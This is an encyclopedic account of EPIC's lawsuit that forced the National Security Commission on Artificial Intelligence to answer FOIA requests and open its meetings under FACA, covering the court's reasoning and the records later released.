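# EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence: the lawsuit that opened the commission's records and meetings

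## The commission, the disclosure laws and how the lawsuit began

*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* is a United States federal case about whether a commission advising Congress and the President on artificial intelligence could keep its records and meetings closed to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a Washington nonprofit that campaigns on privacy and civil liberties. EPIC sued in September 2019 in the federal district court in Washington. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled in its favour twice, holding in December 2019 that the commission had to answer requests for records and in June 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

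### A commission to advise on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019, the annual defence law, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018. The commission was to review advances in AI and consider how the United States should develop the technology to meet its security and defence needs. Congress listed nine subjects and a catch-all, including American competitiveness, foreign investment, recruitment, data standards, ethics and the law of armed conflict. The commission wrote reports and had no power to make rules or decide cases.

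The commission had 15 members. The Secretary of Defense chose two and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. The other twelve were chosen by the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of the House and Senate committees on the armed services, intelligence and commerce. Judge McFadden described this arrangement in the opening pages of his first opinion in the case, *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019).

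Eric Schmidt chaired the commission. He had been chief executive of Google from 2001 to 2011, then executive chairman of Google and of its parent company Alphabet until 2017, and he was still a technical adviser to Alphabet when the commission first met. His vice chairman was Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. EPIC's *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) also lists Andrew Moore, the head of Google Cloud AI; Eric Horvitz, director of Microsoft Research Labs; Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services; and Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle. Most of the other members came from research institutes, universities, investment firms and former government posts. In a notice about the case, EPIC (2019) described the commission as "dominated by representatives of large tech firms". Counting Schmidt, five of the fifteen members came from such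 firms, a strong presence that included the chair but was not a majority.

The commission's funding, up to $10 million, came from the Defense Department's appropriation, although the commission was not part of the department. About 20 staff did the daily work, some of them on loan from the military services and other agencies.

Congress set deadlines of 9 February 2019 for an initial report, 13 August 2019 for a comprehensive one and a year after that for a final one. The commission missed the first two. It first met in March 2019 and delivered the initial report, four pages long, on 31 July. The second came out on 4 November as an "interim report". Under the original law, the commission would have closed on 1 October 2020. Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, attributed its extension to section 1735 of the following year's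 NDAA, which moved the closing date to 1 October 2021 and made the final report due on 1 March 2021.

Congress required the commission to publish all of these reports, apart from any classified annex, so nobody disputed that the public would eventually read its conclusions. EPIC wanted to know how the commission was reaching those conclusions, and whom it was listening to, while there was still time to argue about them.

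### What the two laws demand

EPIC relied on two statutes that work in quite different ways.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public access to existing federal agency records, but not to meetings. Anyone may write to an agency and describe the records they want. The agency has 20 working days to answer, or longer in unusual circumstances, and must hand over the records unless an exemption applies. The exemptions include one for classified material and another, Exemption 5, for internal deliberations. Agencies normally take requests in the order they arrive, but a requester who can show a "compelling need" may ask to go to the front of the queue. The agency has ten days to rule on that. For a group whose main business is spreading information, compelling need means some urgency in telling the public about a government activity.

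The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 requires the committees it covers to announce each meeting beforehand in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, and to let the public attend. People may also appear before the committee or file written statements. The committee must keep minutes and, for as long as it exists, make its papers available for inspection, including agendas, working papers and drafts. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) still apply to those papers, but nobody has to file a request for them, because federal regulations forbid a committee to insist on one, as EPIC pointed out to the commission.

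FACA lets outsiders attend a commission's meetings while it is still working, whereas FOIA alone lets them only reconstruct what it did. Which law bound this commission depended on how Congress had defined an "agency" and an "advisory committee", and the two sides disagreed about both.

### Closed meetings in 2019

The commission acted as if neither law applied. Its press releases and initial report outline its first three plenary (full-commission) meetings. EPIC later filed these documents with the court under the title *Index of Exhibits*.

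| Plenary meeting | Place | Press release | Who briefed the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2019 | Arlington, Virginia | 12 March | Defense and Commerce Departments, intelligence agencies, members of Congress |
| 20 May 2019 | Cupertino, California | 29 May | White House science office, National Security Council, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment |
| 11 July 2019 | Cupertino, California | 12 July | Intelligence agencies, FBI, National Security Council |

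The public learned of each plenary meeting after it was over. Between plenaries, the members met in four working groups, on AI research, national security uses, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation. The commission did not disclose when or where these groups met. By its own count, it had received more than 50 briefings by late May and more than 100 by mid-July.

EPIC said the commission had held "at least thirteen" closed meetings, and McFadden repeated the figure. EPIC cited the commission's initial report, but the meetings in that report add up to twelve, with three plenaries and nine working-group meetings by 11 July. The error hardly matters, because the working groups were meeting monthly and the true total by late September was probably higher. EPIC also alleged a further meeting on 18 and 19 September, which it inferred from a State Department official's public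 schedule and a tweet by someone who had given a briefing. The commission evidently did not count that meeting as a plenary, because it called its 24 October session the fourth.

The commission did not explain in its press releases or initial report why it met in private, so its reasons have to be inferred from its actions and its lawyers' later arguments. Members received classified briefings at both the May and July plenaries. The commission also consulted outsiders. It met academic and industry groups, and in July Schmidt and Work invited essays on five set questions through *War on the Rocks*, a national security website. At the July plenary the members agreed to hold a public conference on 5 November to gather reactions to their first assessments. In the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*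 (2019), the government argued that Congress had given the public no role in the commission's work, and that an invitation to contribute did not entitle anyone to see what others had contributed.

This is a reasonable defence of closing some sessions, but a poor one of the practice as a whole. A classified briefing justifies clearing the room while it lasts, not withholding the meeting's date, and the commission described its briefings as a mixture of classified and unclassified. By February 2020, with the lawsuit under way, the commission had posted summaries of the first three plenaries on its website, and much of their content is housekeeping. For example, the members had set up five working groups in March 2019 and cut them to four in May. Working from the little information available in September, EPIC had told the court that there were four from the start.

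### From the first request to the complaint

EPIC took an interest in the commission before it first met. In December 2018 EPIC urged the committee chairs to appoint people who had endorsed the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, a human-rights framework whose drafting EPIC had led. On 7 February 2019 it wrote to the commission's members, asking them to hold public hearings and to issue no reports until the public had had a chance to take part. EPIC got no substantive reply.

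On 22 February EPIC sent a combined FOIA and FACA request to the Defense Department. It asked for everything relating to the commission, for the overdue initial report, and for notice of and access to all future meetings. McFadden remarked in a footnote that the complaint did not explain why EPIC had sent the request to that department. EPIC's *Reply in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2019) explains that the commission did not yet have a website or a published address, and that the Defense Department, which had transferred the $10 million in December, was the only agency that had acknowledged the commission's existence.

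The department replied within six days that it would process the request but not expedite it, because EPIC had "not clearly demonstrated how the information will lose its value" if the request was handled in the normal order. EPIC appealed on 30 April. The government produced a letter dated 29 May rejecting the appeal, but EPIC told the court that it had never received one.

The commission launched its website, with contact details, at the end of July, and EPIC wrote to it directly on 11 September. Using wording from FACA, EPIC requested all records "made available to or prepared for or by" the commission or any part of it, along with advance notice of meetings and entry to them. It again asked for expedited treatment. The commission replied the next morning with a short, friendly email saying that it had passed the request on for review and would like to host EPIC for a meeting to discuss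 its work, but it sent no records afterwards.

EPIC sued on 27 September, 16 days after that second request. The 20 working days that FOIA allows for an ordinary answer had not passed, but the ten days for ruling on expedited treatment had, and EPIC relied on that shorter deadline. By EPIC's count, the Defense Department had by then held the February request for 151 working days without deciding what to release.

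The defendants were the commission, Schmidt as its chairman, its executive director Ylli Bajraktari, and the Defense Department. The complaint had eight counts:

- Counts I to III concerned meetings. EPIC brought the first under FACA and the other two under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets people sue federal agencies that fail to do what the law requires.
- Counts IV and V concerned the papers that FACA obliges a committee to publish, with one count under each of the same two laws.
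- Counts VI to VIII were the FOIA claims, for missed deadlines, for the refusal to expedite and for withholding the records. The Defense Department was a defendant only to these.

EPIC deliberately paired its FACA counts with APA counts so that if one form of relief was unavailable, the other might still be available. It sought mandamus, a court order compelling an official or agency to perform a clear legal duty, on the FACA counts and an ordinary injunction on the APA counts.

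### The failed injunction

On the day it sued, EPIC also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order to prevent harm that a later judgment could not repair. The motion was much narrower than the complaint. EPIC asked McFadden only to make the commission and the Defense Department process the two FOIA requests immediately, not to open any meetings.

To get such an order, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the order would serve the public interest without unduly harming others. The argument over harm focused on 5 November, when the commission planned to present its interim report. EPIC argued that comments on the report would come too late after that date, and that nobody could attend meetings that had already happened.

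The government replied that EPIC could lobby, comment or sue over any measure that came out of the report without the commission's files. It argued that Exemption 5 would probably protect the interesting documents anyway, since the commission was still deliberating, and that the requests were so broad they would cover travel and expense reports. EPIC answered that it had asked for little more than FACA already required the commission to publish, including drafts, and offered to let the government propose which records should come first. Each side also accused the other of delay. The government complained that EPIC had waited almost four months after the May letter to sue, and EPIC replied that it had been asking for openness since before the commission's first meeting.

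A weakness in EPIC's argument was that its motion rested on FOIA, while the harms it described most vividly, the missed meetings and the lost chance to comment, involved rights under FACA. Faster processing of its records request would not have admitted EPIC to any meetings.

McFadden heard the motion on 16 October and denied it the same day. He later explained in one sentence that EPIC had failed to show irreparable harm, but he did not say which of the government's points had persuaded him.

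The hearing helped EPIC more than its result did. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the hearing revealed that the commission was more likely than the Defense Department to hold the records EPIC wanted. The commission had no other FOIA requests pending, and no staff or procedure for handling one. This considerably weakened the government's complaint that EPIC was trying to get ahead of other requesters, at least as far as the commission was concerned. The hearing also showed that the real obstacle was the government's position that the commission needed no such procedure because FOIA did not apply to it.

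If that was right, how fast the commission worked did not matter. McFadden therefore ordered expedited briefing on the threshold question of whether the commission was subject to FOIA at all. The government moved to dismiss the FOIA claims against the commission on 31 October, and briefing ended on 14 November. Between those dates, the commission published its interim report, while EPIC had still seen none of the commission's internal records.

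## Why the court held the commission subject to both laws

McFadden ruled on FOIA on 3 December 2019 and on FACA on 1 June 2020. Both times he started from the words Congress had used to create the commission. In the second ruling he also withdrew a suggestion he had made in the first. As a result, EPIC lost three of its claims but could win the other two more easily.

### An "establishment in the executive branch"

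FOIA applies only to an "agency". Its definition of the term includes the APA's broad phrase, "each authority of the Government of the United States", and adds specific kinds of bodies, including any "establishment in the executive branch".

Congress used almost the same words in section 1051 of the 2019 NDAA. It established the commission "in the executive branch" and said the commission "shall be considered an independent establishment" as defined in title 5 of the US Code, meaning "an establishment in the executive branch" that is not a department, a government corporation or part of one. That definition applies throughout title 5, which includes FOIA. "Congress could have hardly been clearer," McFadden wrote in the December opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

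McFadden also had a close precedent from the D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind him. *Energy Research Foundation v. Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1990) concerned a nuclear safety board that had refused to release records under FOIA or open its meetings under the Government in the Sunshine Act. Congress had called the board "an independent establishment in the executive branch". The appeals court thought it would take "a tall piece of statutory construction" to give that phrase one meaning in the board's statute and another in FOIA. It also found nothing in the board's statute that excused the board from FOIA, and McFadden found no such exception in the commission's statute.

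EPIC also listed ten other bodies that Congress had described in much the same way, including the Postal Service, the National Archives and the Armed Forces Retirement Home. All ten had web pages for FOIA requests. McFadden conceded that a web page does not prove a legal duty, but he thought the list made an exception for the commission look anomalous.

### The government's case for a functional test

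The government had no direct answer to the wording of FOIA's definition. It argued that McFadden should consider what the commission did rather than read the definition literally.

This functional test comes from the D.C. Circuit's *Soucie v. David* (1971), which considered whether FOIA covered the Office of Science and Technology, a unit of the Executive Office of the President. At the time, FOIA's only definition of an agency was the APA's, which Environmental Law Reporter (1971) called "skeletal, almost tautological". The appeals court made it more specific by asking whether a body has "substantial independent authority in the exercise of specific functions". The office met this test because it evaluated federal science programmes as well as advising the President.

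Congress added the list of bodies to FOIA's definition in 1974. The list includes the Executive Office of the President, but the conference report on the bill said this did not cover the President's immediate staff or units whose "sole function is to advise and assist the President". Courts have followed that report ever since. In *Rushforth v. Council of Economic Advisers* (1985), for example, the D.C. Circuit held that the council was not subject to FOIA because its sole function was to advise and assist the President.

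The government drew a much wider rule from these cases. It argued that a court should set aside the literal text and use the functional test whenever applying FOIA to a body would raise a separation-of-powers problem. It saw such a problem here because members of Congress had appointed most of the commissioners and the President had no control over their work. It said that a body that only gave advice would fall outside FOIA under the functional test.

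McFadden rejected this for three reasons. Courts may choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only when a statute is ambiguous, and he found no ambiguity. By 1990 the D.C. Circuit had already decided several functional-test cases, yet it still treated the wording of the nuclear board's statute as decisive. Most importantly, the test exists to keep Congress from intruding on the President's daily work, and the government had stressed how far the commission was from the President, which was good reason to think the concern did not arise.

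The government's best precedent was *Dong v. Smithsonian Institution* (1997), in which the D.C. Circuit applied the functional test to a body outside the White House. The court also remarked that having so many congressional appointees on the Smithsonian's board would be constitutionally doubtful if the institution wielded executive power. But the D.C. Circuit had to look beyond the text because Congress had never labelled the Smithsonian an establishment in the executive branch. McFadden did not have to, because Congress had given the commission that label. He said that whether Congress could lawfully appoint most of the commission's members was a separate question from whether FOIA applied to it.

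The government had some evidence that others shared its view of the commission. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims* (2020) cites President Trump's statement on signing the 2019 act that he would treat the commission as "separate from the executive branch". House and Senate negotiators acknowledged that statement when they extended the commission a year later. McFadden did not mention the statement in either opinion. It helps explain why the commission acted as it did, but a signing statement cannot override the words "in the executive branch" in the act itself.

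The December ruling denied a motion to dismiss but did not order the commission to release anything. McFadden also let EPIC's claims about deadlines and expedited processing go forward, though he thought they now had little practical importance because the commission had no other request ahead of EPIC's. On 27 January 2020 the commission agreed to expedite the request and sent EPIC a first set of documents.

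### One body, three definitions

Four days later the government moved to dismiss the five counts about meetings and committee papers. It now relied on the ruling EPIC had won, arguing that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee.

Both sides assumed that McFadden had already found the commission to be an agency under the APA as well as FOIA. This helped the government's new argument, and it also helped EPIC, which was relying mainly on the APA to get an order. McFadden told them both were mistaken. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and the APA gives that consent only for suits against an "agency" as it defines the term. A court has to check its own power to hear a claim even when neither side disputes it.

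The Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Law Primer* explains that Congress has never adopted a single definition of "agency". Since 1974 every agency under the APA has also been an agency under FOIA, but some FOIA agencies, including the commission, fall outside the APA.

| Law | What it covers | Is the commission covered? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOIA | Every APA agency, plus listed bodies such as any "establishment in the executive branch" | Yes, because Congress gave it that label | It must answer records requests |
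| APA | Each "authority of the Government", meaning a body with "substantial independent authority" | No, because it could only study and recommend | Counts II, III and V fail |
| FACA | A commission or similar group that a statute sets up to advise the President or agencies, unless all its members are full-time or permanent part-time federal employees | Yes, because it advised the President and its members were temporary | It must open its meetings and papers |

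McFadden changed his mind on the point in the middle row. In December he had remarked that the commission would pass the functional test in any case, because it investigated, evaluated and made recommendations, as the nuclear board did. In June he called this remark "dicta upon dicta", meaning comments that bind nobody, because it had played no part in his decision and relied on a similar aside by the D.C. Circuit.

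He then reviewed the precedents and found that they depended on whether a body has real powers of investigation and whether it can make final and binding decisions. In a 1974 case, expert panels that reviewed grant applications for the National Institute of Mental Health failed the test because the institute made the final decision, however much it relied on their views. The Smithsonian failed because it issued no orders and regulated nobody.

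The nuclear board could compel testimony, demand documents and impose reporting requirements on the Secretary of Energy. The commission had none of these powers, and although it received briefings, it could not compel anyone to give one. McFadden overlooked this difference in December, when he compared only what the two bodies did, so the June analysis is more convincing.

As a result, he dismissed EPIC's three APA counts for lack of jurisdiction. But the same finding weakened the government's main defence, because the precedents the government relied on were about agencies as the APA defines them.

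### Could an agency also be an advisory committee?

In its 2020 *Reply in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss FACA Claims*, the government claimed "almost fifty years of unbroken precedent" for keeping agencies and advisory committees separate.

The line of cases begins with *Gates v. Schlesinger* (1973), a suit to open a meeting of the Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services. The Defense Department argued that the meeting should stay closed because the discussion would reveal the sort of internal views that Exemption 5 protects. That exemption covers only memos within or between agencies, so the argument depended on the committee being an agency or part of one. Judge Robinson held that an advisory committee is not an agency, noting that FACA defines the two terms separately and that the committee had no substantial independent authority.

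McFadden replied that separate definitions can overlap. The Privacy Act, for instance, defines "individual" as a citizen or permanent resident and "Federal personnel" as government employees, and many people are both. He also noted that FACA uses the APA's definition of an agency, and that *Gates* was decided a year before Congress gave FOIA a broader one, so at most *Gates* showed that an APA agency could not be an advisory committee.

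*Wolfe v. Weinberger* (1975) was decided after the FOIA amendment, so McFadden could not dismiss it as outdated. The judge in that case had inferred from FACA's exclusion of committees made up entirely of full-time federal employees that Congress meant to leave out agencies. McFadden objected that this assumes every agency consists only of such employees. He thought it simpler to look at who sits on a body and apply the exclusion directly.

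The government also cited a 1988 opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch. The office had reasoned that advisory committees advise, while agencies are "operating arms of government" with substantial independent authority. McFadden had just found that the commission had no such authority, so he did not need to decide whether the office was right. In three later cases, including one that EPIC lost in 2019, district courts had repeated the rule without considering a body that was an agency only under FOIA.

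McFadden distinguished the precedents on narrow grounds. He doubted that giving advice always rules out having independent authority, but he left the old rule in place for bodies that are agencies under the APA.

### Exemption 5 and the burden of two laws

The government's most practical objection was that FACA makes internal drafts public, while FOIA's Exemption 5 can allow an agency to withhold them. The government called this the "clearest inconsistency" in treating one body as both an agency and an advisory committee.

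McFadden noted that *Gates* and *Wolfe* had addressed the concern that advisory committees would use Exemption 5 to escape FACA. Here the commission was already an agency, and the government cited the same exemption as a reason not to apply FACA at all. He also pointed out that Congress had made FACA's disclosure rule "subject to" FOIA, including its exemptions. If the two laws conflicted over a particular document, a court could resolve the conflict then.

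He therefore did not decide how far the commission could use Exemption 5 to withhold papers that FACA would otherwise open. This mattered because EPIC particularly wanted drafts. EPIC argued in its *Reply in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2020) that even if the exemption applied, it would cover only papers that were both deliberative and written before a decision.

The government also objected to the extra work of complying with both laws. EPIC agreed that there would be more work, but said that this was for Congress to weigh. McFadden thought the duties complemented each other because FOIA was backward-looking and FACA was forward-looking. He added that federal prosecutors already handle at least three overlapping sets of disclosure rules in criminal cases.

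He was probably right that the burden was manageable. According to EPIC, the government's lawyer indicated at a March 2020 hearing that the commission would interpret FACA's records rule and EPIC's FOIA request, which used the same wording, as covering the same records.

### Permanent, temporary or intermittent

The government also argued that the commission fell under FACA's exclusion for committees made up entirely of "full-time, or permanent part-time" federal employees. Congress had made the commissioners federal employees, and nobody claimed that they worked full time, so the argument depended on whether they were permanent part-time employees.

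To define "permanent", the government relied on a civil service regulation under which a position can be permanent if the appointment is not designated temporary by law and is not limited to a year or less. It also argued that, in ordinary employment law, a permanent employee is one who keeps the job for as long as the work lasts. The members would meet that definition because they served "for the life of the Commission".

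McFadden was unconvinced. Congress had called the commission "a temporary organization", and he thought people appointed for the life of such a body were temporary employees. The regulation concerned pay grades, not FACA. The government's own employment-law precedent contrasted permanent jobs with ones that end on a fixed date, and the commission had a fixed closing date.

As a second ground, McFadden held that the members were "intermittent" employees, a category for people whose work is too "sporadic and unpredictable" to schedule regularly. This ground is weaker because the commission and its working groups met fairly regularly, but the government did not affirmatively argue that the members were part-time, and the first ground was enough. EPIC had also offered a sworn account of a meeting on 24 September 2019, three days before it sued, at which the commission's chief of staff described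 the appointments as intermittent, but McFadden did not rely on it.

The judge noted a warning from the D.C. Circuit in a 1993 case about President Clinton's health care task force. That court had said FACA would be "rather easy to avoid" if the government could escape it by briefly putting private citizens on its payroll.

### What Congress left out

The 2019 NDAA also created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to work on cyber policy. Congress did not place that commission in the executive branch and stated that neither FOIA nor FACA would apply to it. The same act excused another technology committee from parts of FACA. Section 1051 does not exempt the AI commission from any part of either law.

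McFadden gave weight to this contrast in both rulings. Courts generally presume that Congress acts on purpose when it includes a phrase in one section of an act and omits it from another. EPIC added that Congress did not exempt the AI commission from FACA when it extended the commission in the 2020 NDAA, though it did exempt an advisory board for the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency. In Levine's summary, McFadden took Congress's silence to mean that FACA applied, because Congress was explicit when it did not want FACA to apply.

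The government answered that Congress's failure to exempt the commission from FACA proved nothing. It cited a 2019 public health law in which Congress had expressly applied FACA to a council on antibiotic resistance, and argued that the lack of a similar provision for the commission was just as significant. McFadden called this a fair point but a weak one, because the example came from a different act. The government also said that Congress had no need for an exemption in the 2020 NDAA, since by then McFadden had ruled that the commission was an agency. He doubted that Congress would take note of a trial court's interim ruling, and in any case he disagreed that being an agency ruled out FACA.

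The comparison shows that Congress knew how to write an exemption, but it is weak evidence that anyone deliberately chose openness for the AI commission. A defence act contains hundreds of sections on unrelated subjects, and different people may have drafted the provisions for the two commissions. McFadden could have reached the same result without the comparison, because the description of the commission fitted FACA's definition "like a glove", in the words of the June opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

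### The order

Winning on FACA did not by itself entitle EPIC to an order, because FACA gives private parties no right to sue and EPIC could no longer rely on the APA. That left mandamus, which EPIC had treated as the fallback. It had even suggested that McFadden could dismiss its mandamus counts as moot if it won under the APA.

To get mandamus, a plaintiff must show a clear right to relief, a clear duty that the official or agency is violating, and no adequate alternative remedy. The government had argued that EPIC could not meet this test whether or not its APA claims were sound. If they were, it had an alternative remedy, and if they were not, its arguments could hardly establish a clear duty. But the APA claims failed because the commission was not an agency under the APA, which had no bearing on its duties under FACA. Their failure also left EPIC without another remedy, so it met the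 third requirement.

Several judges had taken the opposite view of whether an agency could be an advisory committee, but the government never argued that this uncertainty kept the duty from being "clear" enough for mandamus. It argued only that the commission was not an advisory committee, or that EPIC could not call it one after winning on the ground that it was an agency. McFadden treated the second argument as a version of the first. He also rejected an objection that EPIC had not properly pleaded mandamus, which EPIC's complaint mentions in its title.

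He granted EPIC summary judgment on Counts I and IV. EPIC was entitled, he wrote, to writs of mandamus compelling the commission and its officers to do three things:

- give timely notice of the commission's meetings
- open those meetings to the public
- make the commission's records available for public inspection and copying

EPIC was also entitled to a formal declaration that the commission had these duties under FACA. The FOIA claims remained before him.

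## The records and meetings that became public

The commission gave records to EPIC from January 2020 to February 2021, starting four months before McFadden ruled that it must open its meetings. The emails and working papers dealt largely with 2019, when the commission was meeting in private. From July 2020 the public could also watch the full commission meet.

### Fourteen productions

The first production was 105 pages. EPIC reported that in early March 2020 the court ordered the commission to process 800 pages a month, which meant reading them and deciding what to release. EPIC received far fewer than 800 a month. At the ordered rate, the commission would have processed 8,000 pages in the ten months to the end of 2020. By then, the running page numbers that EPIC stamped on the commission's files had reached 2,359, on the last page of a set of Schmidt's emails from NSCAI (2020).

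EPIC lists these productions from the commission:

| Date | Main contents |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2020 | Emails about a footnote in the interim report criticising European data protection law |
| 28 February 2020 | Records showing that the commission knew of EPIC's work on AI |
| 31 March 2020 | Correspondence and a slide deck on Chinese technology |
| 30 April 2020 | Papers from the first three plenaries and the working groups; status reports |
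| 29 May 2020 | More working-group papers; a briefing on best practices for advisory commissions |
| 30 June 2020 | Working-group papers; a report on public-private partnerships |
| 31 July 2020 | Working-group agendas and conclusions; a presentation on AI in the workplace |
| 28 August 2020 | A letter from Schmidt delegating authority; reports on AI research and automation |
| 30 September 2020 | Memos, working-group papers and administrative records |
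| 30 October 2020 | Correspondence with Congress; job descriptions; information on members |
| 30 November 2020 | Emails of Catz, Horvitz and Jassy |
| 31 December 2020 | Emails of Moore and Schmidt |
| 29 January 2021 | Emails of Schmidt |
| 26 February 2021 | Emails of Schmidt and Catz; a risk-management report; a White House budget office memo |

Two other agencies released records. In March and May 2020, the Defense Department (DoD) released records about setting up and funding the commission. According to DoD's *Vaughn Index* (2020), a list of redactions with the reason for each, the department withheld part of a January 2019 email exchange about how to get money to the commission. In July, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released a presentation called "Artificial Intelligence and Threats", which the commission had passed to it for review.

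In October 2020 EPIC agreed to narrow its request to three things: the members' financial and ethics disclosures, the emails of five commissioners (Schmidt, Catz, Horvitz, Jassy and Moore), and records about the drafting of two sections of the interim report, on global cooperation and on ethical AI. The next month NSCAI (2020) reviewed 813 pages and accounted for all of them in a letter:

| Outcome | Pages |
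|---|---|
| Duplicates, including earlier messages in the same email chains | 448 |
| Withheld in full | 155 |
| Released, some with redactions | 139 |
| Awaiting consultation with other agencies | 65 |
| Outside the request | 6 |

Most of the pages that were processed but not released were duplicates, and EPIC lost nothing by their removal. Excluding the duplicates and the six irrelevant pages, EPIC received 139 of 359 pages, or 39 per cent.

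### What the commission held back

The commission removed most names and contact details under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy. It argued in NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) for February that these details added nothing to the public's understanding of government. As a result, EPIC could read the emails about the European data protection footnote but not learn who had written them.

The commission withheld more from EPIC under Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations. For example, it released the one-page agenda of a working-group meeting on 26 April 2019 but removed the questions that staff had drafted for classified briefings. The commission explained in NSCAI's *Vaughn Index* (2020) for July that the questions were part of its decision-making. McFadden had not decided in June how far the exemption could limit disclosure under FACA, and the commission kept using it in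 answering EPIC's FOIA request.

The redactions often left the subject of a discussion visible but removed its substance. In June 2019, Robert Work sent Schmidt a paper on the geopolitics of computer hardware. Schmidt replied that it was "quite accurate" and gave his own analysis in three lettered points, all of which the commission blacked out. The commission also blacked out the takeaways and next steps that one working group prepared for the May plenary. The file that NSCAI (2020) released in April, which includes a staff status update of 13 May 2019, has many similar redactions.

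Other pages were released in full but revealed little, so page counts are a poor measure of how much the public learned. The outside reports that NSCAI (2020) released include the *China AI Development Report 2018*, which Tsinghua University and its partners had written to inform the public. Much of Eric Horvitz's file, from NSCAI (2020), is one email thread about his security clearance, reprinted with each reply.

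In May 2020 EPIC complained that the newly released records, which gave the first public look at the working groups, contained only one reference to the privacy risks of AI. That criticism is fair for the material EPIC could read, but the commission had removed so much of the discussion that it is impossible to tell from the records how often privacy came up.

### The "mass surveillance" slides

EPIC's sharpest publicity concerned NSCAI's *Chinese Tech Landscape Overview* (2019), a deck of more than 120 pages that is labelled as a presentation for the commission and names no author. EPIC wrote in an April 2020 headline that an "internal report" alluded to mass surveillance and to "streets carpeted with cameras". It added in its summary that the report highlighted the "draconian" consequences of China's use of AI.

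All the quoted words are in the deck, but their context changes what they mean:

- **"Killer application".** The author calls mass surveillance a "killer application for deep learning" on a slide about how Chinese AI companies make money. In the technology business the phrase means a use that creates a market for a product. The slide explains that police and security contracts gave these companies most of their early revenue.
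- **"Streets carpeted with cameras".** This comes from a slide about Alibaba's traffic-management system. The author's point is that cameras installed for surveillance also supply data for timing traffic lights and speeding up ambulances.
- **"Draconian".** The word appears in the title of a slide asking how China's social credit system *could* become draconian, followed by five hypothetical steps. On the preceding slides the author argues that Western reporting exaggerated the system, and that local schemes for scoring citizens were still inconsequential pilots.

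The deck describes China's market and does not recommend mass surveillance for the United States, and EPIC's summary presents a warning about the future as a finding about the present. Still, EPIC had reason to be uneasy. The deck treats government surveillance data mainly as a competitive advantage and calls American medical AI "mired" in privacy compliance and regulatory approval. It does say that China's real-name rules destroy online anonymity, but gives far more space to commercial opportunities than to the people under surveillance.

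EPIC's summary also omits strong signs that parts of the deck originated inside Google. Some slides contain links beginning "go/", which Google uses for internal shortcuts. One warns that users of an Indian payments app make journeys that "never touch Google". Another says that "we" should plan for a demand to hand the technology behind TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to a Chinese partner.

Schmidt was then an adviser to Google's parent company, and another commissioner, Andrew Moore, ran its cloud AI business. The deck doesn't show who supplied it or whether the commissioners relied on it. Still, a company's strategy slides in a federal commission's files are better evidence for EPIC's concern about industry influence than the surveillance phrases are.

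### Inside the working groups

The emails describe the working groups' routine. Horvitz's file includes the plan for the first meeting of the group on AI research, on 8 May 2019. In two hours, he, Schmidt and Moore were to hear about research trends in the United States, China and Europe, an academic 20-year plan for American AI research, and an analysis by Govini, a private firm, of Pentagon spending. They would then choose issues to take to the plenary.

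According to a status report of 1 July 2019, in a later set of Schmidt's emails from NSCAI (2021), staff had held more than 80 "engagements" with outside experts. The report's list of recent contacts consists mostly of military and intelligence bodies, universities and think tanks, a broader range than EPIC suggested when it described the commission's private meetings as being with "tech firms, defense contractors, and others". The list names no large technology company or civil-liberties group, although it ends with "many others".

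On 12 April 2019 the commission's chief of staff, Michael Gable, told the members in an email that anything they sent or received on their official accounts was subject to FOIA (Safra Catz's file, NSCAI 2020). Six months later the government's lawyers told McFadden that FOIA did not apply to the commission. The email suggests that the commission's managers started from the view that McFadden later adopted, though a staff message about new accounts is not a considered legal opinion.

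In the other email, from May 2019, Gable told Horvitz that staff had to make sure he did not exceed the service limit for consultants, generally 130 days a year. This fits McFadden's finding that the members were not permanent employees. EPIC received the email six months after he ruled.

Some of the correspondence is about scheduling. In late May 2019, Andy Jassy's office asked to move a working-group meeting because he could not attend on 11 June. The office said that taking part was a high priority for him and offered three other dates. Catz replied that two of them, in the following week, were a "non-starter" for her, and that she had a board meeting on the third date.

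### Schmidt's dealings with Congress

The public records also include Schmidt's emails. On 17 April 2019 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the Senate minority leader, sent him a draft bill and asked for his thoughts, signing off as "Your friend". The bill would have renamed the National Science Foundation and given it a technology directorate with $100 billion over five years. It listed AI and machine learning first among ten fields to fund, and would have let programme managers choose grant recipients without peer review.

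The message went to Schmidt's private office. On 12 May, Schmidt asked the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, whether there was a written response he could send. Bajraktari offered to prepare one by the next day with Pentagon official Joshua Marcuse and others. Schmidt agreed and said they should see if they could help with priorities.

A week later another commissioner, Jason Matheny, told the members that two senators were about to introduce a separate $2.2 billion AI bill and wanted statements of support from industry and academia. Schmidt suggested a "strong statement of support", subject to discussion.

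EPIC said the emails illustrated Schmidt's "close relationship with members of Congress". That is true of Schumer, but most of the other congressional contacts were with leadership staff from both parties. Congress had also created the commission partly to advise it. The staff arranged briefings for House and Senate aides on 28 June 2019, and Schmidt and Work afterwards called their Senate hosts "our most important customer".

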